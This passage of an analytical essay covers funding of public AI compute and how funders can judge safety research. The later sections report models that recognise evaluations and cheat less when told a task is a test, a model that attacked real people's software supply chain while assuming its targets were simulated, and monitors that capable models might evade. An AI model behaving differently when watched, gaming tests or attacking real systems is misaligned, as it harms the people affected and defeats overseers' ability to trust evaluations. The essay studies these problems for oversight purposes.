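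Start-up allocations partly solve this problem. A newcomer can apply with an online form, get an answer within two weeks and use one machine for up to three months to collect the evidence needed for a full request. OpenMined's *Two Years In*, an account by a non-profit partner that supplies the programme with privacy software, says that "simply listing resources on a portal is not enough" and that researchers also need training and direct collaboration.

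In August 2026 the NSF announced $100 million for regional AI centres, initially ten, which would be $10 million each if divided equally (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The NSF presents the centres as a way to speed up scientific discovery by widening access. Wider access would be much easier to evaluate than faster discovery, and would probably be enough to justify the money.

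### Ageing machines and the Edinburgh supercomputer

AI chips lose their relative value quickly. If the computing power that a pound buys doubles every two years, a five-year-old machine does only about 18 per cent of the work of a new one at the same price. A government that announces a machine, spends three years building it and runs it for five will be offering old equipment for much of that time.

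The American pilot ran into this problem at once. One of its first machines was Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that was due to close less than halfway through the pilot. The American Institute of Physics reported that when Congressman Frank Lucas asked how the agencies would fill the gap, Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge called it "a very good question". The position had improved by January 2026. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists about 1,360 chips of a generation that Nvidia introduced in 2022, but also 472 of a type from 2017. NAIRR users share most of these machines with other researchers. Old chips still work well for teaching and small experiments, so ageing hardware weakens promises of national leadership more than promises of access.

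Britain's plans for a supercomputer in Edinburgh show how much decisions about public computing can depend on the budget. In October 2023 the Conservative government chose the city for a planned £800 million exascale machine, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped the project and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer. In June 2025 the same government revived the project with up to £750 million.

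The scientific case for the machine can hardly have changed much in those ten months. The delay may not have reduced the computing power that Britain will get. If the computing power that a pound buys doubles every two years, £750 million in June 2025 would buy about as much as £1 billion in August 2024. But researchers will wait longer for the machine, and the delay left the university with an empty building. A government also can't justify delay this way very often, because the same argument would apply every year.

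Cheaper computing would also account for part of the promised twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource by 2030. At the same assumed rate, it would provide nearly a sixfold increase over five years, so the government would have to increase the value of its equipment only about three and a half times. Whether a twentyfold expansion is enough depends on how fast private capacity grows. If private capacity doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold over the five years, and Britain's public share would shrink even if the government kept its promise.

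### Private spending

The NSF office responsible for NAIRR spent $249 million on all its programmes in the 2025 financial year, according to NSF slides (2026). That excludes construction of a large new supercomputer in Texas. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its own 2025 financial year, more than 300 times as much.

Some of that private equipment reaches researchers as donations. According to the NSF, Nvidia promised the pilot $30 million in support, Microsoft $20 million in computing credits and OpenAI up to $1.25 million in access to its models and accounts. Microsoft's gift equals about a four-thousandth of its planned spending for that year. Donors may also stop giving. Nvidia's promise included $24 million of time on its cloud service, but Dahan and colleagues list that service, along with Amazon's and Google's, as "on pause".

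These figures are a serious objection to any claim that a public programme of this size will keep a country in the lead or make it independent of large companies. NAIRR depends on those companies for much of what it offers. The figures are a weaker objection to the claim that the programme supports worthwhile research, because few academics are trying to train the largest models. Antypas found demand at many scales, though she noted that the largest projects might need several groups to work together.

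### Europe's gigafactories

The European Commission has instead chosen to build on a scale closer to that of the companies. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, more than 70 times the number of recent chips on NAIRR's list. Private investors are to pay most of the cost.

By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries, which it took as a sign of strong demand. But these were non-binding and came from organisations that wanted public support to build or host a gigafactory. They are not evidence of how many European firms would pay to use 500,000 chips. Advance contracts from customers would be much better evidence. As in Britain's Alvey programme, requiring private money provides some protection, but only if governments do not later guarantee the investors against losses.

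In 2024 the European Court of Auditors examined the EU's earlier AI programmes and found that the Commission had vague, out-of-date investment targets and no adequate system for monitoring what the spending achieved. Counting chips would not correct these problems, but the Commission could correct some of them by stating, before construction of a gigafactory starts, how much European start-ups would have to use it, and by when, for it to be a success.

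### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Under the mission, the US Department of Energy is to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform.

The promise is hard to check because there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, although its date and number make it look easier to check than the Japanese plan of 1981. Doubling productivity in ten years means growth of about 7 per cent a year, but a count of papers could double simply because AI helps scientists write them faster. Patents cover only some fields, and economic benefits may take longer than ten years to appear. Even a real doubling would not show that the programme had caused it, because other improvements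 in AI will affect American science whether or not the department builds its platform.

As a nearer goal, the order also told the department to seek to show the platform working on at least one scientific challenge within 270 days. The builders could choose a challenge that suited what they had, so a success would be poor evidence about the larger aim, as the land vehicle's first demonstration was.

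Other programmes have started to describe themselves in the mission's terms. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the new NAIRR centre, told Bruch that the centre is specifically aligned with the mission because it gives a wider group of researchers access to computing and data. The link may help to protect NAIRR's budget. It also ties NAIRR, which can deliver that access, to a promise about the whole of American science. Spending $7 million a year on coordination will hardly affect American science as a whole.

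The Department of Energy could still make the promise testable by choosing a few fields, recording how long particular kinds of discovery take in them now, and asking outside scientists to repeat the measurement every two years. If the department waits until 2035 to define productivity, it will be able to choose a measure that has already doubled.

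## Judging proposals for safety-critical AI research

A reviewer who grants computing time can ignore an applicant's ten-year prediction, because the grant lasts only 12 months. A funder of safety-critical AI research is less free to ignore such predictions, because people may rely on the research to decide whether an AI system, possibly several years away, is safe to build or use.

Suppose a team asks for £500,000 to develop Tripwire, a monitor that reads an AI model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is about to deceive its user. After two years the alarm has never sounded. The model may be honest, or the monitor may be missing every deception. Success in safety research often means an absence of harm, and for some time no harm would be visible in either case.

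The team can also test Tripwire only on today's models. A more capable model might deceive people in ways that leave different traces, or detect that it is being monitored.

A bad monitor can also be worse than none. A company that doubts its model will keep it away from bank accounts and power stations, but may give it access to both if it trusts Tripwire. Suppose that relying on the monitor is worth 1 if it works and costs 10 if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that it works, the company should rely on it only when

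*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 10

which means when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A funder needs much less confidence to pay for the research, because a failed study costs only its grant. A 10 per cent chance may be plenty. The danger is that somebody later treats the grant, or an encouraging first result, as a reason to rely on the monitor.

### How the Alignment Project chooses

Much of this research concerns alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the project also offered £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

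UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the procedure:

1. Applicants send a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and dates, and 200 on the budget.
2. AISI assesses it on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver.
3. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor, an expert whom AISI assigns to them.
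4. A panel that is independent of the sponsors assesses the full proposal. Each funder in the coalition may also score it by its own criteria.
5. AISI pays successful teams monthly in arrears, against milestone reports, and checks a final report to see whether they achieved the agreed outcomes.

Tripwire could do well on all five criteria. Its subject is a priority, the plan is realistic, nobody has built quite this monitor, AI companies could use it, and the team has done similar work. The applicants must discuss risks to the project, but no criterion requires them to explain how anyone would discover that the alarm was silent for the wrong reason. The check on the final report has the same weakness as Bibel's accountant, because a team can deliver everything it agreed to without answering that question.

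UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million. About 7 per cent of applications succeeded, and the average funding per project was £450,000. The original timetable allowed one week for the first assessment. Two people spending 20 minutes each on every application would have needed more than 530 hours in total, so the week was feasible only with a large team or very quick judgments.

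OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. These companies understand the problem and have models that researchers need. But like NAIRR's donors, they have a stake in which faults researchers look for, so AISI would do well to publish how much the companies' scores affected its decisions.

AISI said another round would open in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Comparing the 60 funded teams with the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out could help to estimate the project's net effect, as could a similar comparison using NAIRR's refused applicants for that programme. With groups this small, however, the comparison would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 20 percentage points in the share of teams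 that produce a useful result.

Other safety funds are smaller. AISI's Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, it asks for research that would not otherwise happen, so reviewers consider what a grant would add before awarding it. AI companies and charities set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals.

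### ARIA's gatekeeper

In Britain's other large programme, the funder made the grand promise. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme led by the software engineer David Dalrymple. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) wanted mathematical proof that a model is safe. He argued that tests can show a model is unsafe but give very little confidence that it is safe, because users will try things that the testers did not.

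His proposed "gatekeeper" would work roughly as follows for an electricity grid:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and define what counts as harm.
2. An AI system learns to control the grid in that model.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the chance of harm stays below a fixed limit from every starting condition the model allows.
4. A simple program checks the proof, and the operators use the controller only if the proof is correct.

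In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be no more than 1 in 10,000. A proof can cover infinitely many starting conditions, which no set of tests can do. But the proof applies to the model of the grid, so if the engineers forget that ice can bring down cables, the grid may be unsafe even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple therefore wanted people to audit the models and wanted software to monitor the real grid for differences from the model.

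He built the programme around three objections he expected: that nobody can define real-world safety mathematically, that a system meeting such a definition would not be competitive, and that nobody would use it anyway. One part of the programme was meant to answer each. This is a good way to present a large promise, because readers can see what would count against it. It was harder to check his largest hope, which was that success would help create a worldwide scientific consensus that people could make superhuman AI safe to use in less than 15 years.

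ARIA reserved £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a single organisation to develop the machine learning. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full bids, due by 1 October (ARIA, 2025). Shortly before that deadline, it cancelled the competition.

Dalrymple explains the decision to stop the £18 million competition in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the money was going to buy. He already thought he would choose no winner, but he had not considered stopping the competition until ARIA's technology chief suggested it. The decision applied the idea of net effect well, because the money would have paid for something likely to exist without it.

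ARIA then dropped its planned second round of applications in areas such as energy and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved one of the programme's hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds free tools that let many AI agents write software and prove that it meets its specification.

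ARIA published these changes and its reasons for them while the programme was running. DARPA never did this when it gave up on machine intelligence. But ARIA's new promise differs from the old one, because a firewall with a correctness proof may protect a water company from an AI-assisted attack but does not show that any AI agent is safe.

The definition of success has also become easier to meet. Dalrymple wanted a system that outperformed existing operations in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Ammann's narrow definition is "credible proof points" in important applications and the tools that made them possible. The programme ends in December 2027, and a fair final evaluation would have to report on both definitions.

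### Two American funders

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The foundation warned in its call for proposals that testing a system on a fixed set of examples gives only limited assurance about how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for the whole system, and to support any claim with a proof or with analysis confirmed by experiments.

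Under those rules, Tripwire's team would have had to say exactly what counted as a missed deception and how often the monitor might miss one. This requirement is stricter than AISI's criteria, and it suits dangers that people can already define, such as a collision, better than those they are still trying to describe.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, uses a much lighter procedure. Early that year it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million in five months. Applicants started with a statement of at most 300 words and could request funding for anything from computing credits to a new organisation. A short form leaves little room for promotional language, and a rejected applicant loses only an afternoon. It also leaves more to the judgment of the staff, as ARPA's informal system did in the 1960s.

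### When a safety score measures general ability

A funder that asks for measured progress in safety may receive progress in general capability instead. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, scored dozens of AI models for general capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared the scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Results on many of the safety benchmarks rose closely in line with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. One of these benchmarks was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as an advance in safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

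Suppose a laboratory applies a new safety method to its latest model, and the safety score rises from 60 to 75. If other models of the same general ability score 72 without the method, the method added only 3 points, and the score would have risen by the other 12 without it.

A safety property can improve with capability and still be a safety property. For example, a medical model that knows more makes fewer dangerous mistakes. But AI companies will improve general capability without the funder's help, so the funder has reason to look for safety gains beyond those that capability brings. It can ask applicants to compare models of equal ability, or to test the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues similarly want safety research to pursue goals that experiments can separate from general progress. The funder should not apply this too strictly, because a method that improves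 both safety and capability could still be worth funding.

Capability can now distort safety tests in another way, because more capable models are often better at recognising them.

### Tests that models recognise

UK AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an AISI test in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Opus 4.6's predecessor identified 72 per cent and disclosed this in 11 per cent.

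A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to a funder only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes in its own audits of Mythos 5.2, using tools that read a model's internal activity. A judge model classified 43 per cent of the transcripts as cases where the system treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the other results for the effect.

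*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also cheated in an ordinary programming task with weak scoring rules. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

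A failed test still counts against a safety method, even though passing one is now weaker evidence that the method works. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without a valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that nothing is real.

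### What a passed test is worth

Many funders make staged grants, in which a team receives a small sum first and a larger one if its early results are good. The more likely an unsound programme is to produce good early results, the less those results should reassure the funder.

Suppose 10 of every 100 safety programmes are sound, in the sense that their method would really work. A first test passes 90 per cent of the sound programmes and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. Nine sound programmes pass, and so do 18 of the 90 unsound ones. Only 9 of the 27 that pass are sound, or one in three. The same result follows from the odds, which begin at 1 to 9:

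odds after a pass = odds before × (share of sound that pass ÷ share of unsound that pass)

1/9 × 0.9/0.2 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a one-in-three chance. Passing the test has more than tripled the chance that a programme is sound, but most programmes that pass are still unsound.

The honeypot results give an idea of what happens when a model recognises the test. Suppose each programme tries to stop a model from cheating, and the test consists of four separate runs. If an unsound method leaves the model cheating in 34 per cent of runs, the chance of four clean runs is 0.66⁴, or about 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent assumed above. If the model recognises the test and cheats in only 7 per cent of runs, the chance is 0.93⁴, or about 75 per cent. A pass then raises the chance that the programme is sound from 10 per cent to only about 12 per cent.

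| What the programme has passed | Sound programmes passing, of 10 | Unsound programmes passing, of 90 | Chance that one that passed is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original test | 9 | 18 | 33% |
| A test that the model recognises | 9 | about 67 | 12% |
| The original test, with up to three attempts | 10 | about 44 | 19% |
| Two independent tests, each as good as the original | about 8 | about 4 | 69% |

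The weaker test also wastes money. If the first stage costs £100,000 and the second £1 million, testing 100 programmes and continuing the 27 that pass the stronger test costs £37 million, or about £4.1 million for each sound programme. With the weaker test, which the model recognises, the figure is about £9.6 million. Funding both stages of every programme without looking at the results would cost £11 million for each sound programme, so the weaker test saves little.

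More runs would help only partly. With 22 runs instead of four, the share of unsound programmes that pass would return to about 20 per cent. But sound programmes would also have more chances to fail by accident, and only about 56 per cent of them would pass if accidents are equally likely in every run. The chance that a passing programme is sound would recover to just under one in four. A model that recognised the test every time and never cheated during it would pass any number of runs.

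A one-in-three chance that a method works is a good reason to fund the next stage, but it is far too low to justify relying on the method if that requires 91 per cent. Passing three independent tests as good as the original would be just enough to reach that level. Tests that the same model can recognise are not independent, no matter how many are run.

### A large aim revised in public

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from question to answer, so that researchers need not depend entirely on the model's behaviour. Tripwire would depend on this research. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's team has changed its aims. For years, the team mainly tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts people can interpret and working out how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work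 likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that models now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Another is that recent incidents have left Anthropic with misbehaviour to explain. A third is that a complete account has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are improving, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

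Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made much the same change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven colleagues announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems they could solve directly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal. One example would be checking whether a tool finds a fault that researchers have planted in a model. That two leading teams reached the same conclusion is fairly good evidence that the full aim is a long way off, though they read each other's work and may have been influenced by it.

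Before judging the change a failure or a success, a funder who had backed the original aim would need to know which parts of the old programme the new tools depend on, and whether anyone else still plans to pursue the complete explanation. A proxy task can also mislead, because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose in training. The public explanation at least lets outsiders ask about this. Lindsey could not report that the old aim had missed a deadline, because there is no obvious point at which anyone could declare an aim of full understanding met or missed.

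### Stopping rules

A stopping rule states, before the work begins, which results would end the funding. It protects funders from their own reluctance to admit a mistake. ARIA's cancelled competition shows why such a rule is useful, since the competition might have gone ahead if a colleague had not made a remark.

The rule has to include the number of attempts, because repeated tests help unsound programmes just as repeated grant applications do. An unsound programme with a 20 per cent chance of passing each test has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once in three tries, which is why the chance in the table falls from 33 to 19 per cent.

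Anthropic has published a goal in roughly the right form. In February 2026 it said it would build an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are instructions that get around a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027 the system was to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic said it was moderately confident of success and would write a report comparing the two sets of findings. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. A reader can check the date and the comparison, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the test and judged the result, and a funder would want someone else to do at least the judging.

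The main objection is that a stopping rule may end the wrong programmes. Neural networks would have failed almost any ten-year test set in 1960. In a fast-moving field, a rule can also measure the wrong thing. ARIA changed course because of progress elsewhere, before any of its teams had missed a target, so a rule about the teams' own results would not have triggered the change. A better rule would also list the programme's assumptions, such as "AI companies will not soon build this themselves", and require a review when one of them proves false. The funder could still continue the programme after the review, provided it published its reasons.

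### Paying somebody to find the fault

ARIA's funding now includes a red team, an adversarial reviewer whose job is to make a method fail. Its *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each system. The agency may also make no awards in a given round, which removes the pressure to fund the best of a weak group.

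The evidence for this approach is strongest in computer security. In an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The attackers in such a test do not have to share the builders' view of what is likely to go wrong, and a successful attack is hard to dispute.

Dalrymple's objection to tests applies to red teams too, since a failed attack gives little assurance about attacks nobody tried. In safety research, a red team looking for deception may also disagree with the builders about what counts as deception. The funder can reduce these disputes by having both sides agree on examples beforehand. The funder should also pay the red team the same whether or not it finds a fault, since paying by results would encourage the team to exaggerate small faults.

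The same idea could improve prior review. AISI gives each shortlisted team an expert to strengthen its proposal, and sensibly keeps that expert off the panel. It could also give the panel a second expert whose only task is to write the best case against the proposal. For Tripwire, that person might ask what the monitor would do if a model had learned to deceive without forming any recognisable plan.

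### Repeating the work

In a replication, a different group repeats a study to see whether it gets the same result. Järviniemi and colleagues did something close to this when they recreated the July incident, and they found similar behaviour in models from several companies. Their result is much more useful to a funder than the original incident, which might have been peculiar to one model or test.

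Replication catches errors quickly when researchers publish enough detail. The honeypot experiment first had a more alarming title, which its author changed after a reader's comment.

Results go out of date quickly. The same author had recently reported that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are in a test. Four days later, Fable 5.2 became an exception. Two groups could now repeat the study correctly and reach opposite results, if one used the older models and the other used Fable 5.2. Funders therefore need to say whether a replication should test if the original finding was correct or if it still holds.

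Funders also discourage replication. Under its innovation criterion, the Alignment Project looks for originality beyond "incremental improvements to existing work", which a proposal to repeat somebody else's experiment is unlikely to show. A funder could set aside perhaps a tenth of its money for replication and drop that criterion for those grants. At the Alignment Project's scale, this would be £2.7 million, enough for 27 studies at £100,000 each. It would mean about six fewer new projects, which seems worthwhile if some of the remaining 54 would otherwise mislead people.

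### Spreading the money

AISI's 60 projects range from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. In one, the non-profit LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and memory design could shape an AI system's behaviour. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. These approaches would probably fail for different reasons, which is the main advantage of a varied portfolio.

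If each of 60 projects has an independent 10 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or 99.8 per cent. But if all of them depend on today's methods carrying over to future models, and there is a 40 per cent chance that those methods will not, the chance that at least one project is sound cannot be above 60 per cent. Projects on different subjects can still share an assumption, so a funder could ask every applicant to name the assumption that would most damage the project if it were false, and then count how many projects share it.

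A portfolio also works less well for safety than for most research. A few great successes can make up for many failures when the failures cost only their grants, as with DARPA's early computing research. If six of the 60 projects are sound, the original test would pass five or six of them, along with about 11 unsound ones. An AI company that relied on one of those 11 could do more harm than the sound projects prevent. A varied portfolio also leaves less money for each project. The average Alignment Project grant would pay for a few researchers for two or three years, while a programme such as ARIA's can pay for a shared set of tools that no single team would build.
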